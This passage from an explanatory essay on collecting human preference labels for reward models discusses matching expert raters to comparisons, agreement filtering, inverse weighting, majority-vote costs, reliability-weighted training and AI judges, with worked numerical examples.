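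Experts can also be harsher on work close to their own. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran an experiment within a real grant competition at a US medical school. They randomly assigned 15 of 150 proposals to each of 142 researchers, without revealing who wrote them. Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise. Differences in closeness accounted for 1.1 points on a 10-point scale, which is large compared with the standard deviation of 1.7 points that remained after adjusting for differences between proposals and between evaluators.

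Boudreau and colleagues think experts noticed more of the proposals' problems. Krisch's *Tough Crowd* describes another study in which the harshest critiques often came from the reviewers who knew the field best. These results don't necessarily contradict Li's, because NIH reviewers knew who the applicants were and could benefit from more funding for their own field, while the medical school's evaluators judged anonymous proposals.

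If a pharmacist is equally harsh about two answers, her harshness doesn't affect which one she prefers. But a physiotherapist comparing an answer about exercise with one about painkillers may spot three flaws in the first and none in the second, because she doesn't know enough about drugs to find any. She might then choose the painkiller answer even though it's worse. A safer approach is to have her list the errors in the exercise answer and a pharmacist list the errors in the painkiller answer, so that neither has to choose between a subject she knows well and one she doesn't.

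### Selecting raters who agree

Developers often drop raters who disagree with the majority because they assume those raters are careless. Suppose 80 raters in a pool like direct answers and 20 like gentle ones. The two groups prefer different answers in 40% of comparisons, and the majority verdict always follows the larger group. The 20 raters who like gentle answers then agree with the verdict only 60% of the time, so a developer who removes anyone below 75% agreement would remove them even if they rated carefully.

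A careful rater from the smaller group agrees 60% of the time and has to leave. A careless rater from the larger group, who clicks at random on a third of the comparisons, agrees about 83% of the time and stays. Agreement in the pool rises, but the developer has removed a point of view and kept some careless raters. Filtering individual scores, as Nvidia did, can have the same effect.

Disagreement, even among experts, isn't a reliable sign of poor work. In *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, Boudreau (2026) reviews 52 experiments on peer review and concludes that evaluations depend mainly on who the reviewers are and what they know. Specialists with slightly different training notice different features of the same paper, especially when the work is new, so their disagreement isn't necessarily noise or bias.

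Filtering by agreement distorts the data more when groups differ more. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) studied these differences using an older task, judging whether online news comments were toxic. They recruited three pools of US raters, who identified as African American, as LGBTQ or as neither. Five people from each pool rated each of 25,500 comments, two thirds of which the researchers had selected because they mentioned one of the two groups.

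The table compares the odds that raters in the "neither" pool would apply a label with the odds for raters in the other two pools. Most differences were small, and the odds in the "neither" pool were sometimes higher and sometimes lower.

| Label | Compared with African American pool | Compared with LGBTQ pool |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 1% lower (not significant) | 4% lower |
| Identity attack | 6% lower | 10% lower |
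| Insult | 7% higher | 7% lower |
| Profanity | 5% lower | 4% lower |
| Threat | 29% lower | 18% lower |

The difference for threats affects few comments, though it looks large. For example, if one pool called 5% of comments threats, a pool with 29% lower odds of doing so would call 3.6% of them threats.

The pools differed more on some individual comments. On about 12% of comments, a group's average toxicity score was at least one point away from the "neither" pool's on a four-point scale. Some of this is probably chance, since each average came from only five people. If individual scores for a comment have a standard deviation of 1 point, two identical pools would differ that much on about 11% of comments. Of the comments with these large gaps, 71% mentioned an identity, compared with about 49% of those with no gap. But the researchers had deliberately included many comments that mention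 an identity, so 71% is only slightly above the share in the whole sample.

The study is evidence that identity affects labels, but it doesn't test filtering by agreement, and it covers toxic comments rather than preferences between chatbot answers. Because the average differences were so small, a threshold applied across all comments probably wouldn't have removed many African American or LGBTQ raters for their views alone. It could do more harm on the few comments where the groups really disagree.

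Goyal and colleagues screened raters with a 50-question test that sensibly left out ambiguous examples about the groups in the study. Candidates had to answer at least 75% of the questions correctly. The researchers could therefore exclude people who misunderstood the task without imposing one group's view of the difficult cases.

A developer could also judge raters by whether they give the same answer twice, rather than whether they agree with others. This protects raters who consistently hold a minority view, but it isn't neutral, since removing inconsistent raters changed many of the majority verdicts that Ghafouri and colleagues examined. It seems wise to use more than one kind of check and to look at who fails each one.

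Choosing experts instead of crowdworkers doesn't remove group biases. Goyal and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a classifier trained on expert labels flagged Black-aligned tweets as sexist almost twice as often as White-aligned ones.

### Raters who choose their own work

Raters also influence which comparisons they judge. Higher pay for specialists, such as GlobalLogic's super raters, gives raters a reason to claim knowledge they lack. Even a little exaggeration can ruin matching when real experts are rare.

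A developer that selects raters by self-reported expertise may think it has hired a panel of pharmacists when most of the panel are generalists. In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 raters, all 50 pharmacists say they know about medicines, and so do a tenth of the other 950. The panel would then have 145 people, and 95 of them, about two thirds, would lack the expertise they claim. If pharmacists are right 95% of the time and the others 62%, the panel's average accuracy would be 73%.

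A test would fix most of this. If raters need 24 correct answers out of 30, nearly all the pharmacists will pass and only about three of the 95 others. But the raters would have to give 4,350 test answers before producing any useful labels. The test also loses its value if raters can look up the answers or get them from a chatbot.

In peer review, some reviewers have colluded through their bids, and applicants can influence the match too. According to Li's draft, NIH applicants usually know who sits on the committees, suggest the committee they prefer and get their first choice, although most have only one or two suitable committees to choose from.

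Collusion is less of a worry for preference labels, because a rater usually gains nothing when answer A beats answer B. Raters are more likely to choose comparisons they can finish quickly. If every comparison pays $1, a rater who picks pairs that take two minutes to read earns $30 an hour, and one who picks pairs that take six minutes earns $10. The long, difficult comparisons will then tend to go to people who are unusually conscientious or who don't read them, and neither group is selected for its knowledge. A system that uses past choices to measure interest will also overestimate how much raters like subjects with short answers.

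Paying raters for expected reading time would reduce their incentive to choose short comparisons. Assigning comparisons directly instead of letting raters browse would also reduce it, but raters would then lose the chance to avoid subjects they dislike or know nothing about. If raters can decline a comparison, the developer should record each refusal, because a pattern of declined tasks may be the only sign that they are choosing strategically.

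### How to correct for selection

The simplest precaution is to assign some comparisons at random, which shows how other raters would have judged the same subjects. In the earlier example of pharmacists and lawyers, matching gave 90% correct labels and random assignment gave 80%. Assigning a tenth of the comparisons at random would lower the share of correct labels only to 89%.

But getting some of the labels from randomly chosen raters doesn't correct the bias by itself. If 900 of 1,000 labels on the coffee question come from enthusiasts and 100 come from people chosen at random, 20 of whom are also enthusiasts, 76.8% of the labels still favour the long answer.

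The developer can correct this by weighting each label by the inverse of its chance of being collected. If the 1,000 labels come from a pool of 10,000 people, then 920 of the 2,000 enthusiasts gave one, a chance of 46%. So did 80 of the 8,000 others, a chance of 1%. The weights are 1/0.46, or about 2.2, for an enthusiast and 1/0.01 = 100 for anyone else. The weighted labels then stand for 2,000 enthusiasts and 8,000 others, and the estimate is

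(2,000 × 80% + 8,000 × 40%) / 10,000 = 48%

which is the population's true preference. To train a reward model this way, the developer would multiply each label's contribution to the training loss by its weight.

Weighting makes the estimate less precise. Eighty people now supply 80% of the total weight, and a careless click from one of them counts as much as 46 enthusiasts' labels. The standard error is 4.4 percentage points, about the same as from 130 randomly chosen people, so the developer can't be confident that the short answer wins. Making half the assignments random would cut the standard error to 2.0 points. Capping the weights would also reduce it, but a cap of 20 would bring back much of the bias, with 62% for the long answer.

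Like the method of Saveski and colleagues, weighting can't help if some group had no chance of being asked. It also corrects only for differences the developer has recorded. If the non-enthusiasts who accept coffee questions like long answers more than those who decline do, the estimate will still be wrong.

A developer also shouldn't weight raters' answers to match the general population on every question. For the warfarin question, that would undo the benefit of asking pharmacists. Coyne suggests that weighting by group may be appropriate when raters provide evidence about a community or have authority to decide for it, but probably isn't when they only extend the designers' judgement.

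To tell whether a difference in preferences comes from the subject or the raters, the developer needs lawyers to judge a few medical comparisons and pharmacists to judge a few legal ones. If the lawyers choose the shorter medical answer 70% of the time, as the pharmacists did, shorter answers probably suit medical questions. If they choose it 30% of the time, as they did for legal questions, the difference probably comes from the raters. About 20 comparisons from each group would usually be enough to detect a difference that large, but smaller differences would need many more.

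A lawyer may also choose differently because she doesn't understand the medicine. The developer can reduce this problem by first having a pharmacist check that both answers are correct, so that they differ only in length or tone.

Pairs of answers judged by more than one rater are most useful when each answer is better on a different criterion. If one answer is better in every way, raters with different criteria will all choose it, and the developer learns little about how they differ. In one experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar generated labels from two scores, one for truthfulness and one for following instructions. They tested reward models on pairs in which each answer was better on one score. Accuracy was 64.5% when the two scores were uncorrelated in the training pairs, and 57.8% when their correlation was 0.9.

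Publishing the raters' groups lets others check for all these biases. Goyal and colleagues released all 382,500 individual annotations, so anyone can recompute the results with different weights. But publishing groups can also threaten privacy, because a few details may be enough to identify a rater with an unusual background. Goyal and colleagues had an outside company recruit the raters and received only pseudonymised annotations. They also told raters that their identities would determine their pool. Broad groups protect raters' privacy better but hide more about them. In this study, a rater who was both African American and LGBTQ could belong to only one pool.

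### Random raters can share a mistake

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call random allocation across a representative population the gold standard. That's right if the developer wants to know what the population prefers, but random allocation is a poor way to find out which answer is correct when most people share a misconception.

Say 5% of a pool are pharmacists, who choose the correct warning about ibuprofen 95% of the time, and everyone else chooses it 40% of the time because the other answer is kinder. Random assignment would produce

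0.05 × 95% + 0.95 × 40% = 43%

for the correct answer. The dangerous one wins, and inverse weighting would give the same 43%. The sample represents the population perfectly, including its ignorance.

The grant experiment by Boudreau and colleagues offers some evidence that averaging many opinions isn't enough. They estimated that relying on the experts closest to each proposal would have moved proposals by more than 30 places in the ranking, on average. The results suggest that the closest experts' ranking was more meaningful than the average of larger, less expert groups, particularly among the best proposals. But the proposals' true quality was unknown, so this evidence is weaker than a test with known answers.

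Random assignment and matching by expertise protect against different errors, and a developer can use both on the same question. For example, a pharmacist could first reject dangerous answers about ibuprofen, and randomly chosen users could then compare the remaining answers for length and tone. The developer still has to decide how serious an error must be before the pharmacist's objection overrides users' preferences.

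## When is matching worth more than extra raters, weighted labels or AI judges?

Instead of matching raters to comparisons, a developer could collect more labels for each comparison, give more weight to labels from better raters, or use AI judges.

Matching can be very worthwhile if the right raters are already in the pool. In the earlier pool of ten pharmacists and ten lawyers, matching raised the share of correct labels from 80% to 90%. The developer could also reach 90% by asking three randomly chosen members and taking the majority answer, provided they made mistakes independently. Matching therefore saves two labels per comparison. But often the pool has no pharmacist, so the developer has to hire one.

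### What a majority vote costs

According to CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs*, Mercor recruits for AI training jobs that pay $105 an hour on average. A job for generalists pays $50, and one for people with expertise in psychiatry pays up to $350. That average covers many kinds of work, so it's only a rough guide to what an expert rater costs, and Mercor's clients presumably pay more than the workers receive.

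Suppose everyone takes six minutes per comparison. A generalist's label then costs $5 and an expert's $10.50. If each generalist picks the better answer with probability p, independently of the others, a majority of three is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

which is 84% when p is 75%. The table compares panels of generalists with one expert who is right 90% of the time. In its last column, generalists are still right 75% of the time on average, but they share some misconceptions. They are right 90% of the time on seven comparisons in ten, and only 40% of the time on the other three.

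| Who judges the comparison | Cost | Right, with independent errors | Right, with shared misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One generalist | $5 | 75% | 75% |
| Three generalists | $15 | 84% | 79% |
| Five generalists | $25 | 90% | 79% |
| Seven generalists | $35 | 93% | 79% |
| One expert | $10.50 | 90% | 90% |

Even if generalists' errors were independent, matching the expert's accuracy would take five of them and cost more than twice as much. The developer could save money by asking a third generalist only when the first two disagree, but that still costs about $11.90 on average for 84% accuracy. At $350 an hour, however, an expert costs as much as seven generalists, who would be slightly more accurate if their errors were independent.

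When raters share misconceptions, increasing the panel from three to seven does not make it more accurate. A very large panel would be right only 70% of the time, because it would get every difficult comparison wrong.

The 15-point gap between experts and generalists is an assumption. It seems reasonable for drug interactions but much less so for a general mix of prompts, since MultiPref's experts disagreed with each other about half the time. For questions of tone, spending the extra $5.50 may bring no benefit.

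### How many non-experts equal one expert?

In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) made a well-known early estimate of how many non-expert raters it takes to match one expert. Six experts had rated 100 news headlines for six emotions and for how positive or negative they were. Snow and colleagues collected ten ratings of each from Mechanical Turk workers, then checked how many they had to average to agree with the experts' ratings as well as a single expert did.

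Matching an expert's ratings of emotion in headlines took four workers on average. Two were enough for anger, disgust and sadness, but joy took seven and surprise nine. For fear, even ten workers fell slightly short, with a correlation of 0.689 against 0.711 for an expert. Using several workers was still cheap, since all 7,000 ratings cost $2. But four is a poor guide for questions about medicines, because recognising an angry headline takes no specialist training.

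Snow and colleagues also trained simple systems to predict the ratings. On five of the seven scales, a system trained on one non-expert rating per headline did better than one trained on a single expert's ratings. They suggest this is because an expert's bias affects every label she gives, whereas each set of non-expert ratings came from several workers, whose biases partly cancelled out. A developer who matches by expertise should therefore split the medical comparisons among several pharmacists, even if one pharmacist has time to do them all.

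### More comparisons instead of more votes

Extra labels don't have to go to the same comparisons. Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, studied whether to label many items once or fewer items several times. For a fixed number of labels, their limit on the trained model's extra error is proportional to

√r / (1 − 2b)

where r is the number of labels per item and b is the average probability that those labels, once combined, still leave on the wrong answer. More labels per item reduce b, but they also leave fewer items to learn from. The table shows the result for equally accurate raters choosing between two options. Lower is better.

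| Raters' accuracy | One label per item | Three labels per item |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| 82.5% | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 90% | 1.6 | 1.9 |

Labelling each item once is better than labelling it repeatedly when raters are right at least 82.5% of the time. So if matching raises raters' accuracy from 75% to 90%, the developer can also stop paying for repeat labels. Together, these changes roughly halve the upper limit on error. Halving it without them would take more than four times as many labels. This is only a rough guide, because the actual error can be well below the limit.

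In experiments by Khetan and colleagues, labelling each item once was best even with much worse raters. Their method estimates each rater's reliability by comparing her labels with the predictions of the model being trained. In one test, 100 simulated raters sorted images into ten classes. Each rater had a 20% chance of being always right and otherwise always guessed, so only about 28% of labels were correct on average, yet one label per image gave the best result. The same was true of real crowdworkers' labels for objects in photographs.

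*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) reports a similar result for emotion labels, where the aim was to predict how a panel of people would vote. In all 15 budget settings, spreading a fixed budget over more items beat concentrating it on fewer, and the difference was significant in 14.

This helps developers who train reward models, because prompts and AI-written answers are cheap to produce. But spreading labels more widely doesn't remove misconceptions that raters share. If most raters prefer the kinder answer about ibuprofen, having them label a thousand different questions about blood thinners will teach the reward model to prefer the kinder answer to each one.

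Khetan and colleagues assigned raters at random. They simulated raters who knew some image classes and guessed on the rest. They found that their method's advantage shrank because this kind of reliability is harder to estimate, and they name choosing the right rater for each item as a direction for future work.

### Giving better raters more weight

Weighting works with labels the developer already has. If a rater is right with probability a, independently of the others, her vote should have a weight of

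log(a / (1 − a))

which makes a 90% rater's vote count exactly twice as much as a 75% rater's. Two generalists who agree are therefore as convincing as one expert. But they agree only 62.5% of the time, and when they don't, their votes cancel out.

Snow and colleagues weighted each worker's labels by their accuracy on items with known answers. Compared with a simple majority vote, this raised accuracy by an average of 4 points on judging whether one sentence follows from another, and by 3.4 points on putting events in order. These gains are worth having because the only extra requirement is the test items.

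Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, estimate reliability without any known answers, while fine-tuning a language model to choose among K fixed options. They treat each label as a mixture of the model's own prediction and a random guess:

P(label) = e · P(model gives that label) + (1 − e)/K

Here e is the rater's reliability, from 0 for someone who guesses to 1 for someone who always follows the best answer. It isn't the same as β. Training adjusts both the model and every rater's e to make the recorded labels as probable as possible.

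Suppose there are two options, the model gives B a 10% chance, and a rater picks B. If her reliability, e, is 0.9, the formula gives her label a probability of 14%. If e is 0.1, the probability is 46%, because a guesser picks B half the time. Her label pulls the model towards B about 30 times as strongly when e is 0.9 as when it is 0.1.

In the version of REALM closest to matching, each rater has a separate expertise value, e, for every subject. Ghiasvand and colleagues tested it on three sets of multiple-choice questions with three simulated raters. Each rater was right 90% of the time on one set and 10% of the time on the other two. In the best case, REALM scored 60.4%, against 48.7% for ordinary training that ignored who gave each label, a gain of 11.75 points. Training on correct labels scored 64.8%. When each rater was good at two of the three sets, the same model gained about 1 to 2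 points.

The simulation probably makes ignoring reliability look worse than it is. Ghiasvand and colleagues call the unreliable raters "near-random", but these raters are actively misleading. They are right 10% of the time, on questions where guessing would be right 20% to 25% of the time.

They also tested the simpler version, with one e per rater, on real crowdworkers' labels. REALM beat the best alternative by 2.9 points on average across three datasets, about personal attacks, toxic comments and film reviews. But for these datasets, they had deliberately combined the workers who agreed most and least with the known answers. REALM made no difference on a fourth dataset, labelled by trained raters of similar quality.

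REALM hasn't been tested on preference labels, and it is weakest on two-option questions. In one two-option test, it estimated a reliability of only 0.28 for a rater who was right 90% of the time, although it still ranked her first.

### When nobody competent saw the comparison

Weighting can reduce the influence of bad labels, but it can't replace them with good ones. If 3,000 questions were split evenly among the three subjects in the REALM simulation and each went to one randomly chosen rater, about 1,000 would reach a rater who knows the subject. A weighting method could at best find those labels and mostly ignore the other 2,000. For the same money, matching would produce 3,000 labels, 90% of them correct. Ghiasvand and colleagues didn't test matched raters.

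The problem is worse when experts are rare. If 5% of a pool are pharmacists and each question about medicines goes to three random raters, 86% of those questions won't reach a pharmacist. When all three raters choose the dangerous answer, positive weights can't change the result. The developer could in principle count their labels in reverse, but justifying that would require correct answers to similar questions, which means finding a pharmacist.

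When no competent rater has judged an item, a model can sometimes learn the right answer from similar items that one did judge. This must have happened in the REALM experiments, where most questions had one label from an unreliable rater. Those models had also been trained before, which may have helped them identify the rater who was usually right. Neither is likely to help with a fact that earlier training didn't cover and that comes up in only a few comparisons.

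Other methods handle conflicting labels without estimating anyone's reliability. In *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a reward model for robot movements combines four sub-networks, which can learn different criteria for a good movement. This may keep training from averaging incompatible tastes. The method wouldn't catch a false belief that all the raters share, because their labels wouldn't conflict.

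### Asking AI judges

An AI judge's label usually costs much less than a person's, so a developer could ask dozens of AI judges about every comparison. But they may all make the same mistakes. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites evidence that correlated errors can leave a panel of AI judges with only a few effective votes. A standard formula shows why. If the errors of n judges have a correlation of c, an average of their scores is only as precise as one from

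n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

independent judges. At a correlation of 0.28, which is what the shared misconceptions in the cost example produce, 32 judges are worth 3.3. AI judges also leaned towards the crowd's preferences in MultiPref, so they may repeat the very mistakes that a developer would hire an expert to catch.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, compared AI judges with people for filtering preference data. They started with a reward model and added comparisons from public datasets, filtered in different ways. Filtering by people improved the model's average benchmark score by 2.3 points, while filtering by AI judges alone improved it by 0.1 points, which could be chance.

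They then tested what the same raters needed to do this well by having them judge three similar sets of comparisons, with more help each time.

| What the raters could use | Reward model's average score |
|---|---|
| No new labels (starting point) | 71.0 |
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 |
| Also AI-written notes on the task and what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
| Also search engines and AI assistants, under a strict protocol | 74.2 |

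People with the full set of tools improved the reward model by 3.2 points, eight times as much as the same people did without help. Differences between the sets of comparisons could alone account for up to 0.6 points, so the benefit of the notes is uncertain. The benefit of the full set of tools is too large to explain that way.

Tools could therefore replace some matching. A generalist with a search engine can learn that ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin. The protocol required raters to use a search engine for any task that involved checking facts, even if they didn't suspect a problem.

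The experiment didn't compare experts with generalists, so it doesn't show how much an expert would have added. Tools are probably least useful when a rater needs years of training to understand what she finds. Raters may also start copying the AI assistant, which would bring back the shared errors of AI judges. Liu and colleagues prohibited raters from relying entirely on language models and made them responsible for the final judgement.

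### Which comparisons still need a person?

A developer can also let AI judges handle most comparisons and send the rest to people. *ACT as Human* (2025) does something similar for labels in general. One AI system produces the labels, and another picks out likely mistakes for people to check. If the first system is 80% accurate, people would ideally check only the 20% of labels that are wrong. The second system misses some of these, so a larger human budget helps. Adding a 10% buffer to the ideal budget nearly eliminated the loss in the trained model's performance on four of six datasets.

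*The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) describes a system for online shopping data with three options: a quick answer from a language model, a slower answer from a model that reasons first, or a person. It sends an item to a person when it predicts that both kinds of AI answer will be unreliable. But the study treats the person's label as correct, so it can't show when the person should have been an expert.

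Both systems depend on predicting where AI will fail, which is hardest when an AI judge is confidently wrong. Liu and colleagues' pipeline partly addresses this by testing the reward model on comparisons that people have already checked, then retrieving up to eight similar comparisons for each one it gets wrong. Liu and colleagues sent these to AI judges, along with examples that people had labelled. A developer could send them to experts instead. For example, if the reward model failed on a question about blood thinners, a pharmacist would get the similar comparisons.

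The developer can also match AI judges to comparisons. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (2026) argues that a judge may be worth using on safety questions or deliberately tricky comparisons even if it isn't worth using everywhere. If AI judges differ enough in expertise, choosing between them could be cheaper than choosing between people.

### Conditions that favour matching

Matching can help most when raters' knowledge varies by subject. In the pool of pharmacists and lawyers, everyone is equally accurate on average, so choosing or weighting raters by overall accuracy would gain nothing, while matching by subject gains 10 points.

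Matching is also worth more when raters share misconceptions, because extra votes then add cost without adding much accuracy. If errors are mostly independent slips, a few more cheap labels per comparison may be enough, and using those labels on new comparisons may work even better.

Expertise must also be easy to detect. Matching saves two labels per comparison in that pool, so a rater who is tested on 30 questions in each of the two subjects must judge 30 comparisons before the labels saved make up for the 60 test questions. The much finer measurement considered earlier, with 5,500 test questions per rater, would take 2,750 comparisons to make up. Checking a pharmacist's licence takes almost no effort by comparison.

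Finally, matching matters more when experts have little time. Suppose a pharmacist can judge only 300 of 1,000 medical comparisons, and panels of three generalists with the shared misconceptions described above judge the rest. If the developer picks her 300 at random, 82% of all the verdicts will be right, compared with 95% if she gets exactly the 300 on which generalists tend to be wrong.

Those 300 are hard to find. The developer could ask two generalists about every comparison and call in the pharmacist when they disagree. She would then judge 270 comparisons, but in another 108 difficult ones both generalists would pick the same wrong answer and she would never see them. This would cost about $12,800 and get 86% of the verdicts right. Having the pharmacist judge all 1,000 would cost $10,500 and get 90% right. At these prices, waiting for generalists to disagree makes sense only if she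 doesn't have time to judge everything. Sending her every question that mentions two drugs might work better, because it doesn't depend on a generalist noticing the danger.
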